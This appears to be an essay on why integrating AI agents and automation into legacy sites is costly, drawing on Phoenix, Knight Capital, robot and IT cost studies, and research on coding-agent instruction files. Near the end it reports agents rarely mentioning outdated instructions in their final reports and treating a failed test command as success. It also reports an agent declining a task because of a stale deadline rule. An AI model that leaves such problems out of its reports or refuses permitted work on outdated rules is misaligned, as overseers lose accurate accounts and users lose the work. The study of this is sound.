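The loss of the advisers does not explain all the problems. The 55 departments outside the Miramichi scheme kept their own 800 or so advisers, yet the two departments that the auditors examined both had significant difficulty getting timely and accurate information into Phoenix. But the backlog at Miramichi had already more than doubled in the year before the launch, from about 41,800 requests to 95,600, while staff were still using the old software. Some of that increase came from departments that were still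 transferring their files. The reorganisation and the software both seem to have done harm. The software came second and seems to have done far more, to payroll staff who could not absorb the extra work.

A search could have found much of what the project team needed to know. The pay rules were in writing, though spread over more than a hundred agreements. Comparing two dates would have shown which requests were late, but the procurement department didn't do this until early 2017, a year too late. A capable agent with access to the old records might well have done it in 2012. Searching would have helped less with the judgement advisers used when two rules conflicted or a form was incomplete. To learn about that, the team could have asked the advisers, or run both systems together and investigated every difference.

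Queensland Health, a government department in Australia, had already introduced a new payroll system for 78,000 employees in March 2010, more than a year before Canada signed its contract with IBM. The results were similar, and the recovery eventually cost more than $1.2 billion.

#### The cost and the replacement

In 2017 the government expected to spend $540 million over three years fixing the problems. Between 2017 and June 2025 it spent at least $3.5 billion on Phoenix, according to CP24's *Federal government moving ahead with new pay system to replace Phoenix* (2025). That is more than eleven times Phoenix's original budget, though some of it presumably paid for work that any payroll system would need.

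The replacement is Dayforce, a commercial system. The government originally planned to finish the change by 2034, but in January 2026 it shortened the schedule by about three years, partly to avoid running two payrolls side by side for so long (Auditor General of Canada, 2026). The preliminary cost estimate is more than $4.2 billion, excluding important costs that departments will bear. Global Payroll Association's *Phoenix backlog must be cleared to avoid old errors infecting new system* reports that the Auditor General, Karen Hogan, called this figure "rough" and expected the true one to be higher.

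The government has changed its approach to testing. The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025) describes trials, begun in November 2025, that calculate pay in both Dayforce and Phoenix and compare the results. A second round, with more employees and more complicated cases, was to run from April to June 2026. This is close to what Gartner recommended in 2016. However, Phoenix often gets people's pay wrong, so matching results do not prove that either system is right. When the results differ, somebody still has to work out which one is correct under the rules. The shorter schedule is also worrying because it resembles that of the first project.

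Employees' old pay errors may carry over into the new system. AllMind AI's *Replacing Phoenix pay system will cost at least $4.2-billion, Auditor-General estimates*, a machine-written summary of a press report, gives a backlog of 233,653 cases at the end of September 2025, of which 155,217 were more than a year old. It also mentions a government plan to speed up the work with an AI virtual assistant, but gives no results. Such an assistant could probably help a good deal with routine cases. The old ones may be harder, because a case that staff have been unable to resolve for more than a year is likely to involve missing or conflicting records, and an assistant that reads only those records would face the same difficulty.

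### Knight Capital

The failure at Knight Capital had been possible for seven years before a reused flag triggered it and caused the damage in 45 minutes. The SEC order also explains why the old code that the flag switched on ran out of control, and why the staff made matters worse when they tried to stop it.

Knight's order router took a customer's order, called the parent, and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. The old function, Power Peg, worked the same way. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg when the parent order was complete. In 2005, two years after Knight had stopped using Power Peg, its programmers moved the counter to an earlier place in the router's code. They did not retest Power Peg, and had no obvious reason to, since nobody used it. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending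 child orders after the parent order was complete.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, due to begin on 1 August. Knight's programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's old flag for it. On 27 July technicians began copying the new code in stages to the router's eight servers, but one technician missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure for this work and did not require a second person to check it.

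The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened. One of Knight's internal systems began emailing a group of staff messages that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the opening. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and the staff did not generally read them as they came in.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not send that information to the router. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, an average of nearly 19,000 per order. Senior staff could see a huge position growing in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display the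 limit, and the limit was not connected to the router, so orders kept going out while technicians looked for the fault.

The technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Restoring the previous version is a common and usually safe remedy after a bad update. But the incoming orders still used the flag with its new meaning, and the restored code interpreted it with its old meaning, so all eight servers could now run Power Peg. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the losses, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do this. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC (2013) later announced a settlement in which the firm agreed to pay another $12 million.

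On the morning of 1 August, Knight's staff did not know that the eighth server still had the old code or that Power Peg could no longer stop itself. As far as the SEC could establish, nobody at the firm had noticed the missed server. Knight could have found the old code in minutes by comparing the files on its eight servers, and could have found the fault in Power Peg by running it on a test order.

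A modern coding agent would have had a better chance of preventing this failure than either of the other two. It could have routinely compared the servers after the update, read all 97 emails and searched the code for everything that responded to the flag, though it would still have needed a reason or an instruction to do so. But an agent that had learned general good practice might also have repeated the technicians' mistake of going back to the previous version, and done it faster.

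### The limits of inquiries as evidence

The three cases show in detail how certain failures can happen, but they don't give a failure rate, because governments rarely commission inquiries into installations that work. Estimating a rate requires counting the successful installations too, and statistics of overruns across many projects are at least an attempt to do this.

The same gap makes it hard to say which causes matter. All three accounts describe ignored warnings, but they don't show how often successful projects ignored warnings too. Suppose 10 of 1,000 installations fail badly, all after an ignored warning. If 40 of the 990 successful projects also ignored a warning, then a project that ignores one has a 20% chance of failing badly (10 out of 50). If 490 of them did, the chance is only 2% (10 out of 500). An investigator who studied only the 10 failures couldn't tell which of these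 was the case.

Hindsight is a related difficulty. The SEC was right that a second technician checking the update "could have identified that a server had been missed", and that acting on the emails could have prevented the losses. But it doesn't say how many similar emails the staff received on mornings when nothing was wrong. If there were hundreds, ignoring 97 more was much less negligent. Investigators also know which of many untested pieces of old code caused the trouble. In 2005 the programmers could not tell that Power Peg, an unused function, would matter in 2012.

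The objection about hindsight applies less to the Phoenix audit. The auditors read the emails of ten senior executives and judged the decision to launch by the information available at the time. Before the launch, fourteen departments had raised significant concerns, Gartner had put its warning in writing, and the executives had a summary of unresolved defects. Those warnings were reason enough to think the executives should have waited. GAO's account of Denver relies even less on hindsight, because GAO published it in October 1994, when it did not know whether the baggage system would ever work. The account therefore describes the faults better than it explains their ultimate cause. Calleam Consulting wrote long afterwards and is more confident about motives, although it concedes that the published record does not explain why the managers ignored expert advice.

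An investigator's remit also affects which causes a report emphasises. The SEC was enforcing a rule on market access controls, so it found inadequate controls. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, and no court tested them. The Auditor General of Canada was examining how officials had managed a project, and called Phoenix an "incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". The audit did not cover the decisions that led to centralising the pay advisers. A different investigator might have begun with the 80,000 rules and asked whether any management could have put them all into one system for $155 million. The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* cites a separate review of Phoenix by the consultancy Goss Gilroy, which lists underestimated complexity alongside a premature cut in capacity and a launch without enough preparation.

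The emphasis on management matters for predictions about AI agents because at Denver and in Ottawa, people had found many of the important facts and reported them to somebody in authority, who went ahead anyway. A better search would not have changed those decisions unless it produced evidence harder to dismiss. An agent might produce such evidence, for example by recalculating last year's pay for every employee under the new rules and listing the differences. Somebody would still have to read the list and be willing to postpone the launch.

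Finally, inquiries miss small failures. In October 2011 Knight's staff accidentally left test data in a trading system after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million on the Monday. The SEC described that episode only as background to the larger one. Investigators seldom hear of errors that cost a few thousand dollars or that nobody notices, and hidden facts are especially likely to cause such errors. If the invented wholesaler had billed its 312 customers for goods held at the border, some would have complained and the wholesaler would have issued credit notes, but no official would have written about it. Published accounts of AI agents that have damaged live systems probably have the same bias towards large and visible harm.

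## What it costs to fit robots and software to a site

Cost figures, unlike inquiries, cover installations that work as well as those that fail, because someone pays for them all. They can indicate how much of the money is spent on the new system and how much on making it work at a particular site.

Industrial robots have the longest record. According to The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026), factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025 and had 5 million in operation, more than double the number in operation seven years earlier.

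### The robot's share of the bill

A large robot maker that also works as an integrator told Sanneman and colleagues that robots are now inexpensive but integration is not. It put integration at four to five times the price of the robot, which would make the robot about 17% to 20% of the total. Sanneman and colleagues also heard that big manufacturers struggled to run new robots on the same line as their old equipment. Their study consists of nine interviews with companies and institutes that they chose for their involvement in robotics, so it is good evidence of what well-informed people in the industry believe but weak evidence of what a typical installation costs.

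Other published figures for the robot's share of the total are slightly higher. Soska (2010), in *Guidelines for accurate budgeting for industrial robot systems*, puts it at about 25%, citing "various studies" without naming them. A paper in the symposium volume *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) also gives a quarter. In *Robot investment reaches record 16.5 billion USD*, the International Federation of Robotics, a trade association, estimated worldwide sales for 2018 at $16.5 billion for robots alone and about $50 billion with software, peripherals and systems engineering included, so the robots were about a third.

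Soska's example is a robot that costs about $80,000 and needs perhaps another $200,000 before it can go into production. If the robot's price halved, the total would fall by about 14%, from $280,000 to $240,000. Even if the robot were free, 71% of the total cost would remain. Halving the other costs would save $100,000, or 36%.

| Source of the figure | Robot's share of the total | Fall in the total if the robot's price halves |
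|---|---|---|
| Sanneman and colleagues, one interview | 17–20% | 8–10% |
| Soska, general rule | about 25% | about 12% |
| Soska, $80,000 robot | 29% | 14% |
| IFR, worldwide sales | about 33% | about 17% |

Soska thought a company could probably recover the price of the robot alone within two years, which implies savings of at least $40,000 a year. At that rate, the full installation would take seven years to pay for itself, or six if the robot were half the price.

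None of these sources measured a sample of installations, and some may be repeating one another. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* (2024) says that integration sometimes costs four to five times as much as the hardware, but it takes that range from an earlier work. Which parts count as the robot also varies. Soska warns that suppliers bidding for a contract may quote a low price for the arm and list other necessary parts as optional extras, sometimes even the wrist.

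The rest of the bill also includes costs that are not strictly integration. Soska's budget worksheets list fences, spare parts, training and taxes, many of which would cost about the same at any site. The shares show that the price of the arm matters little, but they overstate how much a company spends on the particular features of its own factory.

Some of those peculiarities appear only after the design is finished. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* reports an integrator's account of a project in which the site had changed since the design stage. A pole now blocked the robot's path, and the integrator had to change the design.

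How companies treat used robots is more persuasive evidence of these costs than any of the percentages. A car manufacturer told Sanneman and colleagues that when it dismantled a production line, disposing of all the robots was often cheaper than reusing them. The manufacturer already owned those robots, so in such cases the extra work of adapting them to a new line must have cost more than buying new ones.

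### Small factories and the promise of cobots

Integration is largely a fixed cost, so it adds the most to the cost of each part in factories that make few of them. If integration costs $200,000 for a production line, a factory that makes a million parts on the line pays 20 cents a part, while one that makes 20,000 pays $10. Small factories also tend to change products more often, and each change may mean paying the integrator again. Automation World's *Cobots and the Rise of Lean Integrators* reports an industry view that traditional integration contracts were rarely below $250,000, which was more than most small and medium-sized firms could afford.

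According to Cyprus Mail's *The robot apocalypse is hard to find*, MIT researchers visited 34 American companies with 500 employees or fewer and found only one that had bought robots in large numbers in the previous five years. That company had the money because a Japanese multinational had taken it over.

*Integrators and Robot Adoption* (Békés, Bonfiglioli and colleagues, 2025) uses Hungarian tax records of sales between firms from 2015 to 2021 to study who buys robots. Of 3,762 firms that adopted robots, 95.3% bought them through integrators. The few that imported robots directly were generally larger. More than a third of the adopters made only one purchase in the seven years, so they had little chance to get better at buying robots. The study counts a firm as an adopter if it bought more than €15,000 of goods or services from an integrator in a year. This probably includes some purchases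 that weren't robots, so the true share of adopters that bought through integrators may be a little lower.

Makers of collaborative robots, or cobots, which are arms designed to work near people, often without a safety cage, promised to lower these costs. Campbell (2020), in *How cobots & lean integrators are bringing automations to SMEs*, describes cobots as safer, more compact, more intuitive, and quicker and cheaper to install than traditional robots. In 2015, the consultancy BCG forecast that robot prices would fall by more than 20% in a decade and that more small manufacturers would be able to use robots. It also expected the number of robots in use to grow by about 10% a year, which is close to the actual rate between 2018 and 2025. But that growth doesn't show that small factories adopted robots, because car and electronics makers bought more than half of the robots sold in 2018.

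Cobots made up only 3.24% of installations that year, according to IFR. Several companies told Sanneman and colleagues that collaborative robotics was in effect "slow-motion robotics", because safety standards limit the speed and force of an arm that works near people. The integrator also had to certify the whole installation, including the tool and the task, though buyers had assumed that a safe arm was enough. Easier programming helped less than its makers had hoped. The car manufacturer said the new easy-to-program arms were not yet speeding up integration because they were not robust enough. It needed robots that could run almost continuously for at least seven years.

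By 2026 few people in the industry still expected integrators to disappear. Stieler (2026), in *Report finds that while 500k+ robots were installed last year*, calls it a myth that cobots would make them obsolete. Stieler's consultancy has built a database of 4,296 companies that install or distribute robots, so it has an interest in integrators being important. An executive of the robot maker Standard Bots, at a discussion that Manufacturing Dive covered in June, called the lack of American integrators the "number one shortage" slowing installations. An executive of Persona AI, another robot company, said that even a perfect robot would take two years to deploy at scale.

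Robot makers might blame integrators for slow sales whatever the real reason, so their complaints are weaker evidence than admissions that go against their own interest. Universal Robots built its business on cobots that are easy to use, yet Chowdhury (2024), in *Universal Robots Struggles to Find System Integrators to Support Growth*, reports that it could not find enough integrators. In *What High-Mix, Low-Volume Automation Really Requires* (Begg, 2026), a manager at the robot maker FANUC says that cobots may lower the barriers but don't remove the engineering decisions on which success depends. The survey *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) still lists integration into existing factories as a practical obstacle for AI models that control robots.

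### Software projects and their overruns

Researchers have written less about how software spending divides between the product and the work of fitting it in, and have instead compared what projects cost with what their owners budgeted. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, which cost $56.5 billion in total. Most of the overruns were fairly small, but a few were enormous. They followed a power law, which allows for far more extreme cases than a normal distribution.

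The average cost overrun of 27% in an earlier sample of 1,471 IT projects obscures this pattern. One project in six overran by 200% on average. Those projects alone add 33 percentage points to the overall average, so the other five-sixths must have finished about 8% under budget on average.

The average overrun also varies widely between samples. McKinsey's *Delivering large-scale IT projects on time, on budget, and on value*, based on research with the University of Oxford, gives 45% for projects with budgets above $15 million. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* quotes a book by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner in which 18% of IT projects run more than 50% over budget, with an average overrun of 447% among them. The overall average would then be about 80% even if every other project had finished exactly on budget.

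This instability comes from how the sizes of overruns are distributed. In the Pareto distribution, a common form of power law, the chance that an overrun exceeds some size x is proportional to 1/x^α. Suppose we sort the overruns into bands, each covering sizes twice as large as the one before. If α is 2, overruns in each band are a quarter as common as those in the previous band and twice as large, so each band adds half as much to the average, and the average is finite. If α is 1, they are half as common and twice as large, so every band adds the same amount and the average has no finite value. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* compares 23 types of project and finds that IT is the only one where α is 1 or less.

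Every real overrun is finite, because the owner eventually cancels the project or runs out of money. In practice, the result means that a sample's average overrun depends heavily on whether it includes one or two of the worst projects. A manager who adds 27% to every budget will overfund most projects and have far too little for the few that could ruin the company.

A bell curve underestimates how often software projects have very large overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues list a survey of 89 software projects with an average overrun of 10% and a standard deviation of 46 percentage points. If overruns followed a bell curve with those values, a 400% overrun would be more than eight standard deviations above the average and would practically never happen. Yet they also cite earlier research that found overruns of that size.

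Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the overruns occur because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a problem in one part can cause problems in others. For example, if each repair leads to an average of 0.5 more, one fault leads to two repairs in total. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 0.95 it doubles to 20. This average is probably higher in old systems with many undocumented connections than in new ones. A computer simulation by Flyvbjerg and colleagues shows that chain reactions can produce this pattern of overruns, but not that they caused the real ones.

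These statistics have other limits as predictions about legacy sites. They don't separate projects at old sites from projects that started from scratch. The sample of 5,392 contains only completed projects, so it leaves out any that were abandoned because they became too expensive. The size of an overrun also depends on the original budget and on when the costs stop being counted. Most of the spending on Canada's Phoenix payroll system came after its launch, so a count that ended at launch would have missed most of the cost.

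### Scripts that work through the screen

Companies can also connect old programs without changing them. Robotic process automation (RPA) uses scripts that operate a program through its screens, as a clerk would. A script might copy an invoice number from an email, paste it into an accounting program from the 1990s and press "save". Van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl argue in *Robotic Process Automation* (2018) that RPA suits tasks too uncommon to justify a purpose-built connection but common enough to justify a script. They expect people to keep handling the rarest cases.

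RPA is cheap to install because it leaves the old program unchanged, but this also makes it fragile. A script typically finds a field by its position on the screen or by an internal label. If an update moves the field or changes the label, the script may find nothing and stop, or it may enter an invoice number in a different field that is now in the same position. A stopped script is soon noticed because work piles up, but misplaced entries may go unnoticed for months.

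Suppose a script uses five programs, each program changes its screens four times a year, and one change in ten breaks the script. The script will break twice a year on average. A company with 200 such scripts will have about 400 breakages a year to repair, or more than one every working day. The breakages will often come in batches, since one update can break every script that uses the same screen.

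Many of the published figures on RPA failures come from companies with something to sell. EY, a consultancy that helps companies install RPA, wrote in *Get ready for robots* (2016) that it had seen as many as 30% to 50% of initial projects fail. Pegasystems, a software vendor, reported in 2019 that 87% of the people it surveyed had experienced some script failures and that 41% found upkeep more demanding than expected. None of these figures measures the cost of upkeep, and a "failure" in the Pegasystems survey could be a script that stopped for ten minutes.

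Academic case studies show that RPA can still pay. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) describes a telephone company with more than 160 software robots that handled at least 400,000 transactions a month. The return over three years was 650% to 800%. This is one successful company, and it had a great deal of repetitive work over which to spread its integration costs, like the large factory that makes a million parts.

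An AI agent that can read a screen should avoid many of these breakages, because it can look for a button that has moved. That ability doesn't help when the meaning of a field changes but the screen stays the same, as with status 40 at the invented wholesaler.

### The bill for AI agents

AI models are becoming cheaper much faster than robots ever did. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

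The arithmetic of the $80,000 robot applies here too. Suppose a company spends $20,000 on using a model and $80,000 on integration. A year later, a similar company doing the same job with an equally capable model would spend about $1,500 on the model and still $80,000 on integration. The total would fall by only about 18%, and integration would make up 98% of it. This assumes the second company doesn't want a more capable model. Companies often buy a better model or give it more work instead, and then the model's share of the bill may not shrink.

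The AI companies' hiring suggests that integration still takes a lot of human work. OpenAI has some of the most capable agents, yet it plans for hundreds of engineers to work inside customers' organisations. It would have little reason to do so if its agents could do the whole job. But the number of engineers might be growing only because the number of customers is growing faster, and the engineers may be there partly to win business or to learn what customers want. The hours they spend on each installation, and whether those hours are falling, would be much better evidence than the number of engineers.

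There is good reason to expect those hours to fall, because an agent, unlike a robot arm, can help install itself. It can write the code that connects it to a customer's database, test the connection and repair it after an update. Software companies are also trying to automate parts of robot integration. Automation World's *Robotiq Announced AI-Enabled Platform for Workcell Integration* (2026) describes a product meant to help users capture data, design a robot's workspace and coordinate the engineering. This is a vendor's announcement, so it is evidence of what the company intends and not of any savings.

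The work that agents can't take over limits how far the total can fall. Suppose that $50,000 of the $80,000 goes on writing and testing connections, and $30,000 on finding out how the site really works, getting permissions and agreeing what the agent may do. If agents did the first part for a tenth of the price, integration would cost $35,000, and the second part would make up 86% of that. Agents can help with some of the second part too, for example by searching old records, but they would still need people to grant permissions and to explain what nobody wrote down.

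The cost of integration will therefore probably fall, but make up a larger share of the total cost of any given job. The savings should be greatest where one site's solution also works at the next. The electronics manufacturer that Sanneman and colleagues visited was standardising the hardware in its robot cells to share solutions between its factories. Similarly, an AI company can reuse a connection to a common payroll program at hundreds of customers, but not the hidden facts it learns at any one of them.

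## Studies of people who maintain undocumented systems

People who integrate a system into a site spend part of their time working out how the site works. Programmers who maintain old software do this every day, and researchers have recorded how long it takes them.

### Where a programmer's time goes

Xia, Bao and colleagues, in *Measuring Program Comprehension* (2018), logged the computer activity of programmers at two Chinese outsourcing companies for two weeks. Their software covered every application, so it captured reading in a web browser as well as in programming tools. Of the 410 programmers invited, 83 agreed. The researchers dropped five whose hours were unusually short or long, which left 78 people on seven projects and 3,148 hours of work.

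The programmers spent 58% of their time understanding the software, 24% moving around in it, 13% on other things and only 5% editing code. These shares are approximate because the tracking software inferred activity from signs such as a drifting mouse, which it counted as reading. Earlier studies that Xia and colleagues cite found that understanding took from 35% of the time, for ten people doing set tasks, to 70%, for 18 people, only seven of them professionals. Siegmund remarks in *Program Comprehension* that the time programmers need to understand code has stayed constant for thirty years.

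Programmers on maintenance projects spent a larger share of their time understanding the software than those building something new. The share fell with experience, from 66% for people with less than three years in the profession to 44% for those with more than five. After more than 20 mostly similar projects, one senior programmer could guess from the requirements alone how the code would look, but expected to be slow again on an unfamiliar kind of project. Two interviewees who had led the rebuilding of legacy systems with few or no documents estimated that programmers on those projects spent more than 90% of their time understanding the software.

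Xia and colleagues replayed 200 sessions in which someone had spent over 20 minutes trying to understand something, to find out why it took so long. Code comments were missing or inadequate in 46% of the sessions, and other documents were missing or unclear in 40%. Five of the ten programmers they interviewed also blamed unfamiliarity with the customer's business, yet the researchers attributed none of the 200 sessions to it. Recordings show what a person is reading but may not reveal gaps in their knowledge of the customer.

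Time studies also measure effort rather than failure. The newcomer at the invented wholesaler would have spent very little time on status 40 and still got it wrong. A programmer who reads for an hour may be confused or just careful.

The seven projects sampled were also fairly easy cases. The oldest had been running for less than six years. The researchers had to leave out work at clients' premises and projects with strict security rules, and this excluded work probably included some of the more peculiar systems. Nearly half of the time spent on understanding was spent in web browsers, and 43% of the sampled web pages were searches for solutions to technical problems. An AI model already knows much of what those pages contain and reads code far faster than a person, so agents should save a lot of this time, whether or not they make fewer mistakes about the site.

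### What maintainers use instead of documents

Programmers at the two companies spent only 10% of their time reading in document editors. Seven of the ten interviewees said suitable documents were often missing or incomplete, so they preferred to read the code or search the web. Programmers also experimented on the running system, and about 24% of the sampled web pages were ones they had opened in the project's own application to test it or reproduce a fault. Old records helped less, and in 12 of the 200 long sessions programmers had to go through several versions of a document to find the description they wanted.

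The study almost certainly undercounts help from colleagues. Email and online forums made up 6.5% of the sampled pages, but the logging left out meetings and could not record questions asked in person. *Knowledge Activation* calls the time that senior engineers spend answering such questions an "institutional knowledge tax".

Colleagues also leave, and Xia et al. cite staff turnover of 20% to 35% at IT companies. If those rates are annual and everyone is equally likely to leave, 12% to 33% of the original team will remain after five years.

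### Old systems in the US government

Some systems have outlasted nearly everyone who built them. For *Information Technology* (2025), GAO asked 24 federal agencies for the three old systems they most needed to modernise. It scored the resulting 69 systems on 16 attributes, such as age, supplier support and security risk, and picked the 11 with the highest scores. These are 23 to 60 years old, with a median age of 41. Eight use outdated programming languages, four have unsupported hardware or software, and seven have known security weaknesses. Both of the Treasury's systems among the 11 use COBOL, a business language from 1959, and assembly code, instructions written for one type of processor. Fewer and fewer people have the skills to maintain either kind of code.

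Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's work on legacy IT, said in *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025) that the staff who knew how to maintain old government systems have often retired or left the government. Some manufacturers have gone out of business, so agencies can't get spare parts.

GAO drew up a similar list of ten systems in 2019. According to FedScoop, agencies had modernised three of them by February 2025, at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense. They expected to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or more, and had no date for the last. Of the 11 systems on the newer list, only three had a plan that covered the milestones, the work and what would happen to the old system. The Department of Defense had no plan for its 60-year-old system. Siefken and Fadel reported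 in *Old government tech poses cybersecurity risks, warns GAO official* (November 2026) that some federal systems still dated from the moon landing.

GAO chose the systems in the worst condition, so three out of ten is not a typical success rate. Missing knowledge is only one cause of the delays, and Walsh also mentioned a shortage of money. A system's age and language don't prove that it is undocumented, since an old COBOL program can have an excellent manual.

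Agencies still use the 11 systems on the list for tasks such as processing taxes, which shows that people can keep very old systems working for decades after most of the experts have gone. Maintainers presumably do this partly by changing as little as they can. Small changes are much easier than replacing a system, because a replacement has to reproduce everything the old one does. An agent that makes small repairs would have the same advantage.

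### Instruction files for coding agents

The obvious remedy is to write the local knowledge down. Many software projects now do this for coding agents in a text file in the project's repository, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent's software loads at the start of every session. The file typically gives the commands for building and testing the program, the location of its main parts and the steps for routine changes. If the wholesaler had put one line about customs holds in such a file, an agent would probably have left the 312 orders alone.

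Companies have also begun to write longer guides. Yahoo has given its agents 87 "skills", each a package of instructions, tools and company rules for a particular task. *Knowledge Activation* reports an anonymous survey in which 67 engineers estimated that the skills saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week. That figure is self-reported and doesn't measure how many mistakes the agents made, and the paper's author works at Yahoo.

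*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) reports that controlled evaluations of instruction files in 2026 gave mixed results. Gloaguen and colleagues compared agents that had no file, a file written by a model or a file written by developers, and found that the files did not consistently increase the number of tasks solved. The files raised the cost by more than 20%, according to *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026). Lulla and colleagues, however, tested an agent on 124 proposed code changes and found that it typically finished sooner and produced less text when it had a file. Shepard and Albrecht improved their files by testing them on artificial bugs, and their agents then solved more tasks.

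The content of the rules may have mattered surprisingly little. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which randomly chosen rules worked about as well as rules that people had selected. This may be because agents could work out most of what they needed from the code. A line that repeats the code can at best save an agent some time. A line about status 40 would supply information the code lacks, but an average over many tasks could easily miss a large benefit from a few such lines.

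### When the files go out of date

A written rule helps only while it is accurate. Mehtiyev and colleagues report that Treude and Baltes ran an automatic checker on the instruction files of 356 repositories, and it flagged possibly outdated references to code in 23.0% of them. Some of these flags are probably false alarms. The checker looks only for references to code, so it would miss a rule whose meaning had changed if every name in it was still valid.

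Mehtiyev and colleagues then tested how an outdated line affects an agent, using three real examples from active open-source projects. One gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved, one gave the old location of a piece of code, and one gave an old location in its instructions for adding a component. After the lines became wrong, maintainers edited the files containing them 2, 13 and 4 times but left the lines in place.

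The researchers planted 22 small bugs and had two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, fix each one several times. In some runs the line was out of date, in others the researchers had corrected it, and in the rest they had deleted it. Everything else stayed the same across the 732 runs. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent used the old location.

| Line in the file | Outdated | Corrected | Deleted |
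|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents followed an outdated line when their task involved what it described. In the program with the outdated test command, every fix ended with running the tests, so nearly every agent used the command. None of the tasks required the code whose listed location was wrong, so no agent looked for it. Deleting a line did not always help, because some agents guessed the old folder from how the rest of the code was arranged.

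The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had. Sonnet took about two more actions per run with the outdated test command, 7.8 instead of 5.8, but the researchers call this result exploratory. They could not detect a difference for Haiku or for the other two lines. Two extra actions are trivial, although they recur in every later session that uses the command.

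The command's failure is more worrying because it looked like a success. The old folder no longer existed, so the command ran no tests and ended with an error. But the agents had passed its output through a second command that shortens long output, and the system reported that the second command had succeeded. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated line, its first check of the repair tested nothing, though it later noticed and ran the tests properly. An agent that stopped at the first apparent success would have delivered untested code.

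Agents used the old location in 133 runs. They went on to find the right one in 130 of these, but mentioned the problem in their final report in only 21. None suggested correcting the instruction file, and none changed it in any of the 732 runs. People seem to do somewhat better, though the evidence is slender. In 30 of the 200 long sessions that Xia and colleagues replayed, the programmer ended by adding a comment to the code that had caused the difficulty. The comparison is loose, since the agents were told only to fix a bug. A standing instruction to report and repair outdated lines might well change their behaviour, but the researchers did not test one.

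A wrong folder is also about the easiest outdated fact to recover from, because the agent soon discovers that the folder is missing. Agents do worse when nothing reveals the error. Mehtiyev and colleagues describe an experiment by Xu and Wu with 40 small projects whose instruction files specified one coding style while the existing code used another. Agents followed the file in 90.1% of the choices. In a similar experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, agents did worse with a bad recommendation than with none. They chose the better way of writing the code every time when the file recommended it, 33% of the time with no recommendation, and never when the file recommended the worse way.

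Xu and Wu largely fixed the problem by telling agents, in one added sentence, to prioritize the existing code. That is sensible advice for coding style, where the code shows what the programmers actually do. It would not have helped at the wholesaler, where the program was as out of date as the manual.

### Rules that outlive their reasons

Instruction files also accumulate rules that nobody needs any more. People usually add a rule after an agent makes a mistake, and have little reason to remove it later. According to Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, Chakrabarti examined 1,867 repositories and found that, on average, an instruction file more than triples in length over its lifetime, and that older instructions are less likely to be deleted than newer ones.

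Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tracked the growth of written rules for AI agents in a personal repository of notes and small programs for job applications, language study and household deadlines. Three AI tools edited the repository daily under a shared set of rules. Whenever an agent made a mistake that might recur, the repository's owner added a written rule or an automatic check. The rules grew from about 4,900 words to 17,400 in 18 days. Pruning by hand cut them to 11,900, but three weeks later they were back above 15,000.

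Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested whether the rules were still needed by choosing five past mistakes and restoring the repository to its state just before each fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then repeated each original task three times without the fix and three times with it. One mistake, leaving outdated totals in the documents, happened in all three runs without the fix. With the fix, an automatic check prevented it in the two runs that reached that point. Three other mistakes did not happen in any run, with or without their fixes.

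The fifth task produced no result because another rule told agents to put off inessential work when a deadline was near. The restored files contained deadlines from a few days earlier, which looked imminent by the computer's clock, so the agent declined the task in all six runs. The rule was reasonable when its owner wrote it, but the owner had not anticipated this situation.

This evidence comes from one person's repository, with three runs per condition. Three mistakes did not recur, but only one of them was a proper test of whether a written rule was still necessary. The original mistakes also came from different models, so they may have disappeared for reasons other than progress. The pattern still resembles the old workarounds at legacy sites that nobody dares to remove, and here it developed in weeks. Agents make such rules easier to test than a workaround in a factory. The 30 replays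 took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

### Whether agents can keep documents current

People neglect documents because writing them takes time they would rather spend on something else. Agents save much of that time. They can describe a program in minutes, and a company can have them check every document each night. If they did this well, the decay of instruction files would be temporary.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi measured how well current models find outdated statements by having them audit a copy of the repository from before 47 real ones were corrected. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of them in a single audit, Claude Opus 5.5 found 41% and Claude Haiku 5.5 found 26%. At least 93% of the problems reported in each audit were genuine, so a person could act on the reports without wasting much time.

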